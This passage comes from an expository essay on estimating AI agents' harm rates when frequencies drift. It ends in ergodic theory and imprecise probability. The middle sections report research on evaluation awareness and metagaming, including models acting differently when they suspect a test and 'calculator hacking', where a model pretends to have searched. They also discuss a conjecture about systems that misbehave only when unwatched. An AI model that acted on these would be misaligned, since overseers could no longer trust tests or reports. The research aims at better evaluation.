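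The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Selecting only the requests that followed a misrouted one from the same user would therefore have given a misrouting rate far above 0.8%. The average was a bad guide for an individual user, who was likely to have either no misrouted requests or many. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

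On 25 August, Anthropic introduced two more faults. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a reply to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September and two larger models until 28 August. The other involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending partly on what the computer had just calculated and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Selecting only the trials that engineers were inspecting could therefore change the frequency of errors.

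Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The percentages above are shares of requests affected by a fault, and the harm rate would have been lower. An evaluator who had tested Sonnet 4 in July would have had no reason to expect these faults, since the model's name and parameters had not changed.

### New users, memory and long runs

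After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery probably does more damage in those conversations than in requests for code. A change in use can therefore lower a model's expected utility even if the model flatters people as often as before.

Selecting one group of users can change the frequency of harm, as selecting the database tasks did earlier. If the mix of users keeps changing, the overall frequency may not settle.

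In a rare measurement of such drift, Williams and colleagues compared how often the same model misbehaved in different weeks of its deployment. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though the largest changes came with new models. The researchers caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these weeks, so they cannot attribute the variation to users alone.

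Some of this variation must also be chance. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations spread over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. Misbehaviour with a constant underlying rate of 5 in 100,000 would appear in fewer than one conversation a week on average, so its observed rate would fluctuate from week to week.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour without any update. Suppose an agent with a harm rate of 0.4% saves a wrong note about where a customer keeps her backups, and then does serious harm on 10% of her later tasks. Selecting only the tasks that follow a harm to the same customer would give a much higher frequency of harm than the average, so the randomness axiom fails even if the overall frequency settles. OpenAI reported that users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

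Short tests can also miss changes that build up. In its first post on sycophancy, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Long-running agents raise a similar problem, since each step depends on the steps before it. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, and concluded that a useful test should match the length of runs in deployment. Published harm rates for runs of different lengths are hard to find, so it is unclear how quickly agents drift during a run.

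### Reactions to the system

People may change what they do because of the system or a prediction about it, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an app that names the fastest route to a destination, after which so many drivers take that route that it becomes congested. The survey also counts attacks on a model as performative prediction, since attackers adapt to the model they face.

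The same thing can happen to a forecast of an agent's harm rate. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast each month, and customers check the agent's work more carefully when the forecast is high. If the forecast is p, the actual rate that month is

f(p) = 0.008 − 0.6p

A forecast of 0.008 makes customers careful, and the rate falls to 0.0032. If the developer then uses each month's rate as the next forecast, customers relax and the rate rises to 0.0061. The rates in the following two months are 0.0044 and 0.0054, and the sequence approaches 0.005, where the forecast and the resulting rate are equal.

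A forecast that comes true once people have acted on it is performatively stable, a term that *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits to Juan Perdomo and colleagues. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an earlier survey, says their 2020 paper founded the field, but also goes back to work from the 1950s by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. All three asked whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. Suppose the forecast p and the outcome f(p) both lie between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, at least one correct forecast exists, because f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, so f(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1.

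The developer may still never reach the correct forecast. Suppose that customers react more strongly, so that the rate is 0.0125 − 1.5p, or zero when that is negative. A forecast of 0.005 would still be correct, but a first forecast of 0.006 leads to rates of 0.0035, 0.0073, 0.0016 and 0.0101, and the rate then alternates between 0 and 0.0125. With equally many tasks each month, the overall frequency of harm settles at 0.00625, which satisfies the limit axiom. But the rule "take the tasks from every second month" eventually selects only tasks with no harm, so the randomness axiom fails. If the periods of high and low harm grew longer and longer, the overall frequency might not settle.

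*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that all applied machine learning affects what it predicts, and that institutions should stay continuously involved instead of treating a stable point as the goal. In practice, evaluation is difficult because the harm rate may depend on the evaluator's own decision. An agent that handles a few tasks under close supervision might do serious harm on 0.2% of them, but the rate could be higher if she uses it for everything and stops checking its work.

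Developers also respond to failures. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. Customers benefit from this, but it makes the earlier record less informative about the system they now have.

### Behaviour that depends on signs of a test

The evaluator knows which trials are tests before she sees their outcomes, so "take only the test trials" is an admissible selection rule. If the frequency of harm among the test trials differs from the frequency among all trials, then tests and uses together do not form a collective, and the frequency of harm in testing differs from the frequency in deployment.

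Suppose an agent does serious harm on 0.1% of test tasks and 0.8% of the same kinds of tasks in use. Its expected utility is 0.85 based on the test rate, well above the older tool's 0.60, but only 0.50 in use. More test tasks would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Tests can also overestimate harm. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that models may behave worse in a simulation because their actions there have no consequences.

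"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Only a change in actions affects the frequency of harm, but most measurements cover recognition or what the model says.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks about being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, returns to this training run. This stage of training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and did not include tests for misaligned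 behaviour such as deception. When the model was given such tests, the share of samples whose reasoning mentioned a test for misaligned behaviour rose from 2% to 20.6% over the stage. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero.

More talk of tests sometimes went with more misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how a scenario is scored or monitored. Between the end of this stage and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in one scenario, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Where metagaming fell, the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

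Later figures vary widely. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the experiments of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% for 11 of 15 models. These studies used different tests, so their figures do not form a trend. A low rate is weak evidence that a model does not recognise tests, since it may recognise one without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this about its own results.

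Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of test and deployment records and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment record, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. These results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted.

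Researchers can test whether the test label changes behaviour by changing only whether a task looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes this design and calls the resulting difference in safety the "Safety Validity Gap". *Value Leakage* (2026) tried a simple version while studying whether models' values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model, so the randomness axiom clearly fails for that behaviour.

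Other results conflict on whether models behave differently when their reasoning mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little difference in behaviour on benchmarks, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised one model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and tests, so an evaluator would have to check her own agent on her own kind of task.

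A good test result can be hard to interpret when a model is highly aware that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of early versions, but the models mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results were strong evidence.

However, a test can still be representative when an AI system recognises it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicions raised by the task itself from those raised by the test environment. An agent that suspects a test because the task looks odd may also suspect one when customers give it the same task, so the frequency of a behaviour in testing can still match its frequency in use. Clues in the environment, such as a fake file system, are a bigger problem because they are absent in real use.

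### Tests built from real use

One way to remove such clues is to build tests from real conversations. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll wrote about these "production evaluations" on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025, and the June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues followed up on that post.

The researchers take a conversation with a released model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders then check the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the frequency of each kind in these responses to forecast its frequency after release. They can check the forecast later by running the same graders on real conversations.

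When asked to classify records, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. It gave the same label to between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which used conversations with GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

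| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often models would show particular behaviours had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. When the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in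 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the rates for GPT-5.2 would continue. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before seeing the outcomes. They produced the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

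To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The misbehaviour rates still differed from those in use because the simulation did not fully reproduce the model's software and tools in ChatGPT. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Counting only simulated trials therefore changed the frequency too, even though GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. Evaluation awareness is only one reason test and deployment frequencies differ, and here it was probably not the main one.

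A median error of a factor of 1.5 could still matter to the evaluator in the running example. If her forecast harm rate is 0.004, an error of that size would put the true rate as low as about 0.0027 or as high as 0.006, the break-even rate. Half of all errors would be larger. She may also have to use public conversations, because only the developer has the private ones. With a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

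Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the agent's tools and tested the method on 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulation lacked extra information, such as a copy of the code, the model picked the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

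### Waiting for an opportunity

Replaying old conversations cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity its predecessor never had. Some researchers worry that a future system might behave well until it can do serious harm without anyone stopping it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a related possibility, in which a model behaves well only when it expects to be monitored. Such a model could misbehave in deployment whenever it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that nobody was watching.

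This is a conjecture, unlike the changes in frequency above. The researchers did find metagaming in real use, in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses and 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. Metagaming does no harm in itself, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment, so these cases fall far short of showing that a model chooses when to misbehave.

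If such a system existed, the rule "take the trials with an opportunity" would give a very high frequency of harm, even if the rest of the record was clean. Suppose that one task in 100,000 offers an opportunity and the system always takes it. A harm with a utility of −50 would lower average utility by only 0.0005 per task. But a system that waited might do something much worse than wipe a customer's records, and a harm with a utility of −1,000,000 would lower the average by 10 per task. A test of 500 ordinary tasks has about a 0.5% chance of including even one opportunity. The evaluator could create opportunities, as AISI did in its hacking scenarios, but the model might then recognise the test.

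## How much change can a long-run frequency survive?

An agent's behaviour can keep changing and still produce a long-run harm rate. Relative frequencies settle when trials are independent and have constant probabilities, but they also settle under much weaker conditions. The table lists these conditions from strictest to loosest.

| Condition | Example | Relative frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|
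| Independent trials with constant probabilities | Every task has a 0.004 chance of harm | Settles at 0.004 |
| Stationary and ergodic | One harm makes another more likely on the next task | Settles at one value, but more slowly |
| Stationary | Training fixes the harm rate at either 0.002 or 0.032 | Settles at one of two values |
| Asymptotically mean stationary | Harm is more common at weekends | Settles, although the risk keeps changing |
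| None of these | Harm rates alternate over ever longer periods | May never settle |

### Birkhoff's theorem

Suppose an agent's chance of serious harm is 0.502 on a task that follows a harm and 0.002 on any other task. The overall rate r must satisfy r = 0.502r + 0.002(1 − r), so r is 0.004. If the first task also has a 0.004 chance of harm, the process is stationary. Because the harms come in clusters, an evaluator needs about three times as many tasks to estimate r as precisely as she could with independent trials. But the relative frequency of harm still converges to 0.004 with probability 1.

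The American mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that averages settle in every stationary process. Let X₁, X₂, … be the outcomes and let f assign a number to each, such as its utility, or 1 for a harm and 0 for anything else. If f has a finite expected value, then with probability 1

(1/n)[f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ)] → E[f | I] as n → ∞

Here I stands for all the invariant facts about the course the process takes, meaning those that deleting the first trial would not change. "The harm rate settles above 0.006" is invariant, but "the first task does harm" is not. A stationary process is ergodic if every invariant fact has a probability of 0 or 1. Knowing I then adds no information, so the average converges to the ordinary expected value E[f].

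*The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, proves the result by cutting the sequence into blocks. Let U be the highest value to which the running average keeps returning, and L the lowest. Starting from any trial, the average of the outcomes since then eventually reaches at least U − ε, where ε is a small margin. The block ends there and a new one begins. Since every block has an average of at least U − ε, so does a long stretch of blocks. (Very long blocks could invalidate this step, but in a stationary process they are equally rare at every point.) Because the process is stationary, the average over any number of trials also has the same expected value, E[f], so the expected value of U cannot exceed E[f]. By a parallel argument, the expected value of L cannot be below E[f]. Since U is never less than L, the two must be equal with probability 1, which means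 the running average converges.

The theorem does not say how long this takes, and with rare server faults it could take many years.

### A training run with two possible harm rates

In the earlier example of repeated training runs, nine in ten models have a harm rate of 0.002 and the rest have a rate of 0.032, so the average is 0.005. Before training, the probability of any series of outcomes is the same wherever observation starts, so the process is stationary. But the relative frequency of harm will settle at either 0.002 or 0.032, not at the average of 0.005.

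The process is not ergodic, because the invariant fact "the harm rate settles above 0.006" has probability 0.1. Birkhoff's theorem still holds, with E[f | I] equal to the harm rate of whichever model the training run produced. The lecture notes on *Ergodicity* stress that under the theorem almost every course has a limit, but different courses can have different limits.

Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) sets out this result, known as the ergodic decomposition. The outcomes behave as if one ergodic process were selected at random at the start and then generated all of them. In this example, the selection happens during training.

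According to *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components*, a long enough record will show which process was randomly selected, if there are only countably many possibilities. With only two possible harm rates, the probabilities change quickly. If the model does harm on its first task, the probability that it is the bad kind rises from 10% to 64%, and the chance of harm on the next task rises from 0.005 to about 0.021. A hundred tasks without harm reduce the probability of a bad model to about 0.5%. These calculations require knowing both harm rates and how common each is, which an evaluator could learn only from other training runs.

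### Asymptotically mean stationary processes

A process can have a long-run average even if it is not stationary. Suppose an agent's harm rate is 0.002 from Monday to Friday and 0.009 at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix faults. The process is not stationary, because the chance of harm on the first task depends on whether observation starts on a Friday or a Saturday. But if the agent does the same number of tasks every day, its long-run harm rate is (5 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.009)/7 = 0.004.

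A process is asymptotically mean stationary if its probabilities settle when averaged over starting points. Let C be any event in the sequence, such as a harm or two harms in a row, and let Pᵢ(C) be the probability that C occurs starting from trial i. The condition is that

m(C) = lim (1/n)[P₁(C) + P₂(C) + … + Pₙ(C)] as n → ∞

exists for every C. The averaged probabilities m are themselves stationary, because moving the starting point by one trial changes the average of n terms by at most 1/n. Any process that repeats in a cycle meets the condition, as *Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability* (2012) notes. So does an agent that becomes stationary after its last update, however many updates came before.

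Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for all long-run averages to exist. The central result is an equivalence:

A process is asymptotically mean stationary ⇔ for every bounded f, the average of f converges with probability 1

In this statement, f may depend on later outcomes as well as the current one, so it can count patterns such as two harms in a row.

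One direction of the proof is short. Let f be 1 when C occurs and 0 when it does not. The expected value of f's average over n trials is (1/n)[P₁(C) + … + Pₙ(C)]. The average always lies between 0 and 1, so if it always settles, its expected value must settle too, and m(C) exists.

The other direction uses Birkhoff's theorem. "The average settles" is an invariant fact, so it has the same probability from every starting point and under m. Since m is stationary, Birkhoff's theorem implies that this probability is 1.

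An evaluator who only wants expected utility can use a weaker condition than Gray and Kieffer's, which covers every pattern in the sequence. Suppose an agent's harm rate is always 0.005, but its harms occur singly in some periods and in adjacent pairs in others, and these periods keep getting longer. The frequency of adjacent harms may never settle, so the process need not be asymptotically mean stationary, but the average utility per task still settles.

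The settled average may also be a poor basis for decisions. In the weekend example, the agent's average expected utility is 0.70, better than the older tool's 0.60, but at weekends it is only 0.45. An evaluator who switches to the older tool at weekends gets an average of about 0.74.

### Old trials in the average

A change that happens once can mislead an evaluator even more than a regular cycle, because she may not know to look for it. Suppose an agent has a serious harm rate of 0.002 for 9,000 tasks and 0.010 for the next 1,000, perhaps because of one of the updates or server faults described earlier. On average it does serious harm 18 times in the first period and 10 times in the second, so the cumulative rate is 28/10,000 = 0.0028. From that rate, she would calculate an expected utility of 0.90 − 50 × 0.0028 = 0.76, but the agent's current expected utility is 0.90 − 50 × 0.010 = 0.40.

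If the new rate lasts, the cumulative rate will eventually approach 0.010, but it will take another 8,000 tasks to reach the break-even rate of 0.006. An evaluator who waits until then will have accepted about 90 serious harms since the change, and she would have been 1,800 units of utility better off with the older tool.

Cumulative rates also look more stable than they are. After n trials, the next trial changes the average by less than 1/n, so a graph of the average flattens as the record grows, even if the agent is still changing.

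An obvious remedy is to count only the most recent trials, but a shorter record is noisier. In the drift example, just after the 10,000th task, the choice looks like this:

| Most recent tasks counted | Average estimate | Bias from old tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| 2,000 | 0.0060 | −0.0040 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | −0.0072 | 0.0005 |

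The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. With 100 tasks it is as large as the harm rate. With 10,000 tasks the evaluator gets a precise estimate of a rate that the agent no longer has. The combined error is smallest with about 1,150 tasks, so including a few tasks from before the change helps. But she could work this out only if she knew when the change happened.

If the harm rate drifts steadily, there is a limit to how accurate any such estimate can be. Let the rate be about h and change by d on each task. An average over the last w tasks lags behind the current rate by about dw/2, and its variance due to chance is about h/w. The expected squared error is therefore

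d²w²/4 + h/w

which is smallest when w = (2h/d²)^(1/3). For a harm rate near 0.006 that rises by 0.001 every 1,000 tasks, the best window is about 2,300 tasks and the typical error is 0.002, a third of the rate she is trying to measure. Counting more tasks would make the estimate worse. Even if the drift were ten times slower, the best window would only reduce the error to about 0.0009.

Choosing a window also raises a difficulty for the frequency account of probability. The 0.010 in the drift example is supposed to be the agent's current probability of harm, but this is not a long-run frequency of the actual sequence unless the agent stops changing. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) object in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* that conceding that a probability varies over time does not explain what such a probability means. A frequentist could answer that it is the frequency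 that would result if the present version kept doing the present kind of work. This makes sense for a model version that a developer could keep running, but it refers to a hypothetical sequence and so faces some of Hájek's objections.

### A harm rate that never settles

An earlier example had no limiting frequency because its runs of successes and failures kept doubling in length. A changing harm rate can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's harm rate alternates between 0.003 and 0.009, and each period contains twice as many tasks as the last.

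| Period | Tasks in period | Harm rate | Total tasks | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.009 | 3,000 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.003 | 7,000 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.009 | 15,000 | 0.0070 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 0.003 | 31,000 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 0.009 | 63,000 | 0.0070 |

At the end of a long period, that period makes up about half of the record, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. The current rate therefore has weight 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and the other rate has weight 1/3. The cumulative rate is about (2/3) × 0.009 + (1/3) × 0.003 = 0.007 at the end of a bad period and (1/3) × 0.009 + (2/3) × 0.003 = 0.005 at the end of a good one. It swings between these values forever and crosses the break-even rate of 0.006 in every period.

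Real harms are random, so an actual record would not match the table exactly. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) studies models of this kind, where trials are independent but can have different probabilities. With enough trials, the relative frequency of harm stays close to the average of those probabilities, so it settles only if the average does. In this example the average does not settle, and the process is not asymptotically mean stationary.

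The swings persist because the periods grow in proportion to the whole record. If each period had 1,000 tasks, the cumulative rate would settle at 0.006. It would also settle there if the periods had 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 tasks and so on, because each would be a smaller and smaller share of the total. If each period were ten times as long as the last, the cumulative rate would swing more widely, between about 0.0035 and 0.0085. A long-run frequency can therefore exist even if change never stops, provided that the effects of the change average out over the record.

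Each period can contain twice as many tasks as the one before without lasting any longer. If a service's usage doubles every month while its harm rate alternates from month to month, the cumulative rate per task follows the table. An average that weights every month equally would settle at 0.006. No service can double its usage forever, but a fast-growing one could show this pattern for as long as anyone keeps the record.

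Although this agent has no long-run harm rate, its current rate becomes easy to estimate. From the eleventh period on, each rate lasts for more than a million tasks, so the most recent 10,000 tasks nearly always come from a single period. The agent that changed once after 9,000 tasks has a long-run rate, yet its cumulative record was misleading for thousands of tasks. The existence of a limit can matter less to an evaluator than how quickly the rate changes relative to how quickly she can collect trials.

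### Can a record show whether a frequency converges?

No finite record can prove or refute convergence. After the 63,000 tasks in the table, the agent could keep the same harm rate forever, in which case the frequency would settle, or it could continue to alternate. Both futures are consistent with everything the evaluator has seen, and the same would be true after 63 million tasks.

A relative frequency converges to p if, for every margin ε, after some point it always stays within ε of p. A large swing doesn't refute convergence, because that point may come later, and a long stable period doesn't prove it, because the claim covers every later trial. By contrast, a single harm would refute the claim that an agent never does harm.

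Hubert, who defends frequentism, accepts that a frequency can still move away after it seems to have converged, and that a limit cannot be deduced from a finite record. Fröhlich and colleagues call the assumption of convergence a matter of faith. De Finetti thought the principle that frequencies are stable had no solid foundation.

Birkhoff's theorem cannot establish that a long-run frequency exists without assuming stationarity, which is also a claim about endless future trials. The law of large numbers similarly assumes independent trials with constant probabilities. Fröhlich and colleagues add that whether convergence has probability 1 depends on which probabilities one starts with. Under probabilities that follow the doubling periods above, convergence has probability 0. To use either theorem as evidence of convergence, a frequentist would need an independent reason for choosing one set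 of probabilities over the other.

An evaluator can still test narrower claims, such as that the harm rate is constant. In the drift example, suppose she found 10 harms in the last 1,000 tasks and 18 in the first 9,000, a comparison she had planned in advance. If the trials were independent and the rate constant, the chance that at least 10 of the 28 harms would fall in the last 1,000 tasks is about 1 in 4,000. She can reject a constant rate with some confidence. But she has not refuted convergence, because the rate might stay at 0.010 from then on.

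### Gorban's measurements

Igor Gorban, a researcher at the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine, has looked for unstable averages in physical data. In *Phenomenon of statistical stability* (2014), he reports experiments suggesting that real processes are generally unstable, but that the instability is significant only over long observation periods. Fröhlich and Williamson cite his work and recent climate studies as a reason to consider models without stable frequencies.

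*Statistically instable processes*, an earlier paper by Gorban, relates the stability of an average to how the power of random fluctuations depends on their frequency f (how fast they oscillate). In many physical processes, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, with power proportional to 1/f^β. Averaging over a longer period smooths out the fast fluctuations but also includes more of the slow ones. Gorban finds that the average is stable if β is between 0 and 1 and unstable if β is 1 or more. The doubling periods have a similar effect, because a longer record includes slower swings.

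The same paper claims that some stationary processes are unstable. If "unstable" meant that averages have no limit, this claim would contradict Birkhoff's theorem, which applies to any process that is stationary in the sense defined above and has a finite expected value. The paper must therefore use at least one of the terms "stationary" and "unstable" in a different sense.

Like any finite record, Gorban's measurements also can't show whether a slow swing that lasts as long as the experiment would eventually average out. They show that averages can remain unsettled for a long time, but not that the averages have no limit. They also concern physical processes, so they are not direct evidence about how often software fails.

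Andrei Khrennikov, a mathematician interested in theories without stable frequencies, is less convinced that unstable data are common. He admits in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) that he could not find experimental data that violated stability. He knew of examples from biology, but they concerned hidden features of the processes. He also suspects that people design measuring devices to detect only repeatable phenomena, which would make unstable ones hard to find even if they were common.

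In *Why the measurement precision of real physical variables is limited*, Gorban argues that unstable averages limit how precisely anyone can measure a physical quantity, however many measurements they take. This may be his most useful conclusion for an evaluator. Estimates of the steadily drifting harm rate have a similar limit. In both cases, an error estimate that assumes independent trials with a constant probability will keep shrinking as the sample grows, even after the actual error has stopped shrinking.

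### Convergence as an idealisation

Von Mises's defenders treat convergence as an idealisation, like the frictionless surfaces of mechanics. Vervoort describes the stabilisation of frequencies as a well-corroborated scientific hypothesis. A finite record cannot strictly refute it, but on this view that does not matter, because scientists judge an idealisation by how well it works over a wide range of cases. *Remarks on the use of objective probabilities in Bell-CHSH inequalities* (2022) points out that coin tosses and other games of chance support the idealisation of convergence.

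Convergence is a good idealisation for coins but may not be for software, because a coin keeps roughly the same shape from one toss to the next, whereas developers change an AI system on purpose and users adapt to it. Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky, whom Fröhlich and colleagues quote, suspected in 1993 that ordinary statistical stability breaks down when deliberate human activity is involved.

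Fröhlich and colleagues treat both convergence and divergence as idealisations of a finite record, the first for a record that is approximately stable and the second for one that keeps shifting. An infinite sequence whose relative frequency swings between 0.005 and 0.007 for ever is no more observable than one whose frequency settles at 0.006, but it may be a better model of an agent whose developer keeps changing it.

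An evaluator can choose between these idealisations by considering how long she will use the agent. If she plans to use one fixed version for a month on familiar work, and its harm rate has stayed near 0.002 in several separate samples, treating that rate as a limit is unlikely to change her decision. If she is approving the agent for three years of updates, she has little reason to expect a single rate, and a model with a range of rates may be more accurate.

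## How can options be ranked when frequencies never settle?

An evaluator who expects an agent's harm rate to keep swinging has no single probability to put into the expected-utility formula, but if the swings stay within limits, she can use those limits. In the example with doubling periods, the harm rate alternates between 0.003 and 0.009, and the cumulative rate swings between about 0.005 and 0.007 forever. If the agent always completes 90% of its tasks, its average utility per task swings between 0.55 and 0.65, while the older tool's stays at 0.60. Victor Ivanenko and his colleagues in Kyiv developed a decision theory for such cases that replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions.

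### The statistical regularity of a sequence

A value is a limit point of the cumulative harm rate if the rate keeps coming back arbitrarily close to it, however long the record gets. Here 0.005, 0.007 and every number between them are limit points. Late in the record, each new task barely changes the rate, so the rate passes close to every value in between as it moves from 0.005 to 0.007. The rate started at 0.003 but never comes back, so 0.003 is not a limit point.

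Any sequence of relative frequencies has at least one limit point. The frequencies all lie between 0 and 1, so at least one half of that interval contains infinitely many terms of the sequence. The same is true of at least one half of that half, and so on, and these intervals shrink to a limit point. The argument also works for several outcomes if we replace the single frequency with the whole distribution of outcomes.

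Ivanenko called the set of all limit points the statistical regularity of the sequence. For the agent, this set consists of every distribution in which success has probability 0.90, serious harm has a probability h between 0.005 and 0.007, and harmless failure has the remaining probability. If the frequencies settle, the set has only one member. In *Expected utility for nonstochastic risk*, Ivanenko and Pasichnichenko (2016) call a sequence stochastic if its frequencies settle and nonstochastic otherwise. They take the distinction from Kolmogorov, who saw no general reason why unpredictable phenomena should obey probabilistic laws.

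### Upper and lower expectations

Each distribution in the set gives the agent an expected utility. The lowest and highest of these are its lower and upper expectations:

lower expectation = min over p in P of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ)

upper expectation = max over p in P of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₖuₖ)

where P is the statistical regularity. Ivanenko and Pasichnichenko prove that the limit points of the average utility are exactly the expected utilities of the distributions in P. The agent's average therefore keeps returning to every value from 0.55 to 0.65, and to no others.

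This already covers a case that Hu's theorem left out, in which ever longer runs of an outcome worth 0.5 were interspersed with runs that alternated between outcomes worth 1 and 0. Every distribution in that agent's statistical regularity gives the outcomes worth 1 and 0 equal probabilities, so the lower and upper expectations are both 0.5.

Upper and lower expectations had already appeared in a theory of belief. De Finetti's evaluator has one price at which she will buy or sell a bet. The statistician Peter Walley allowed her two, a highest buying price and a lowest selling price. With a lower expectation of 0.55 and an upper expectation of 0.65, she would pay up to 0.55 for the utility of one of the agent's tasks and demand at least 0.65 to supply it, but she need not trade at prices in between.

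Walley called an upper expectation coherent if it meets three conditions. It never exceeds the highest possible utility. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number multiplies it by the same number. The upper expectation of a sum is no more than the sum of the upper expectations. *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) shows that limit points always produce coherent upper expectations, so Walley's theory of beliefs and the paper's theory of frequencies share the same mathematics.

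The third condition allows for highs that occur at different times. Suppose a second agent has its good periods exactly when the first has its bad ones. Each has a range of 0.55 to 0.65, but an evaluator who splits every period's tasks evenly between them gets a steady 0.60. If their good periods coincided, the split would still range from 0.55 to 0.65. Each agent has the same statistical regularity in both cases, so the evaluator cannot work out the value of a combination from separate records and has to look at both agents over the same stretch of time.

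### Conditional frequencies and the generalised Bayes rule

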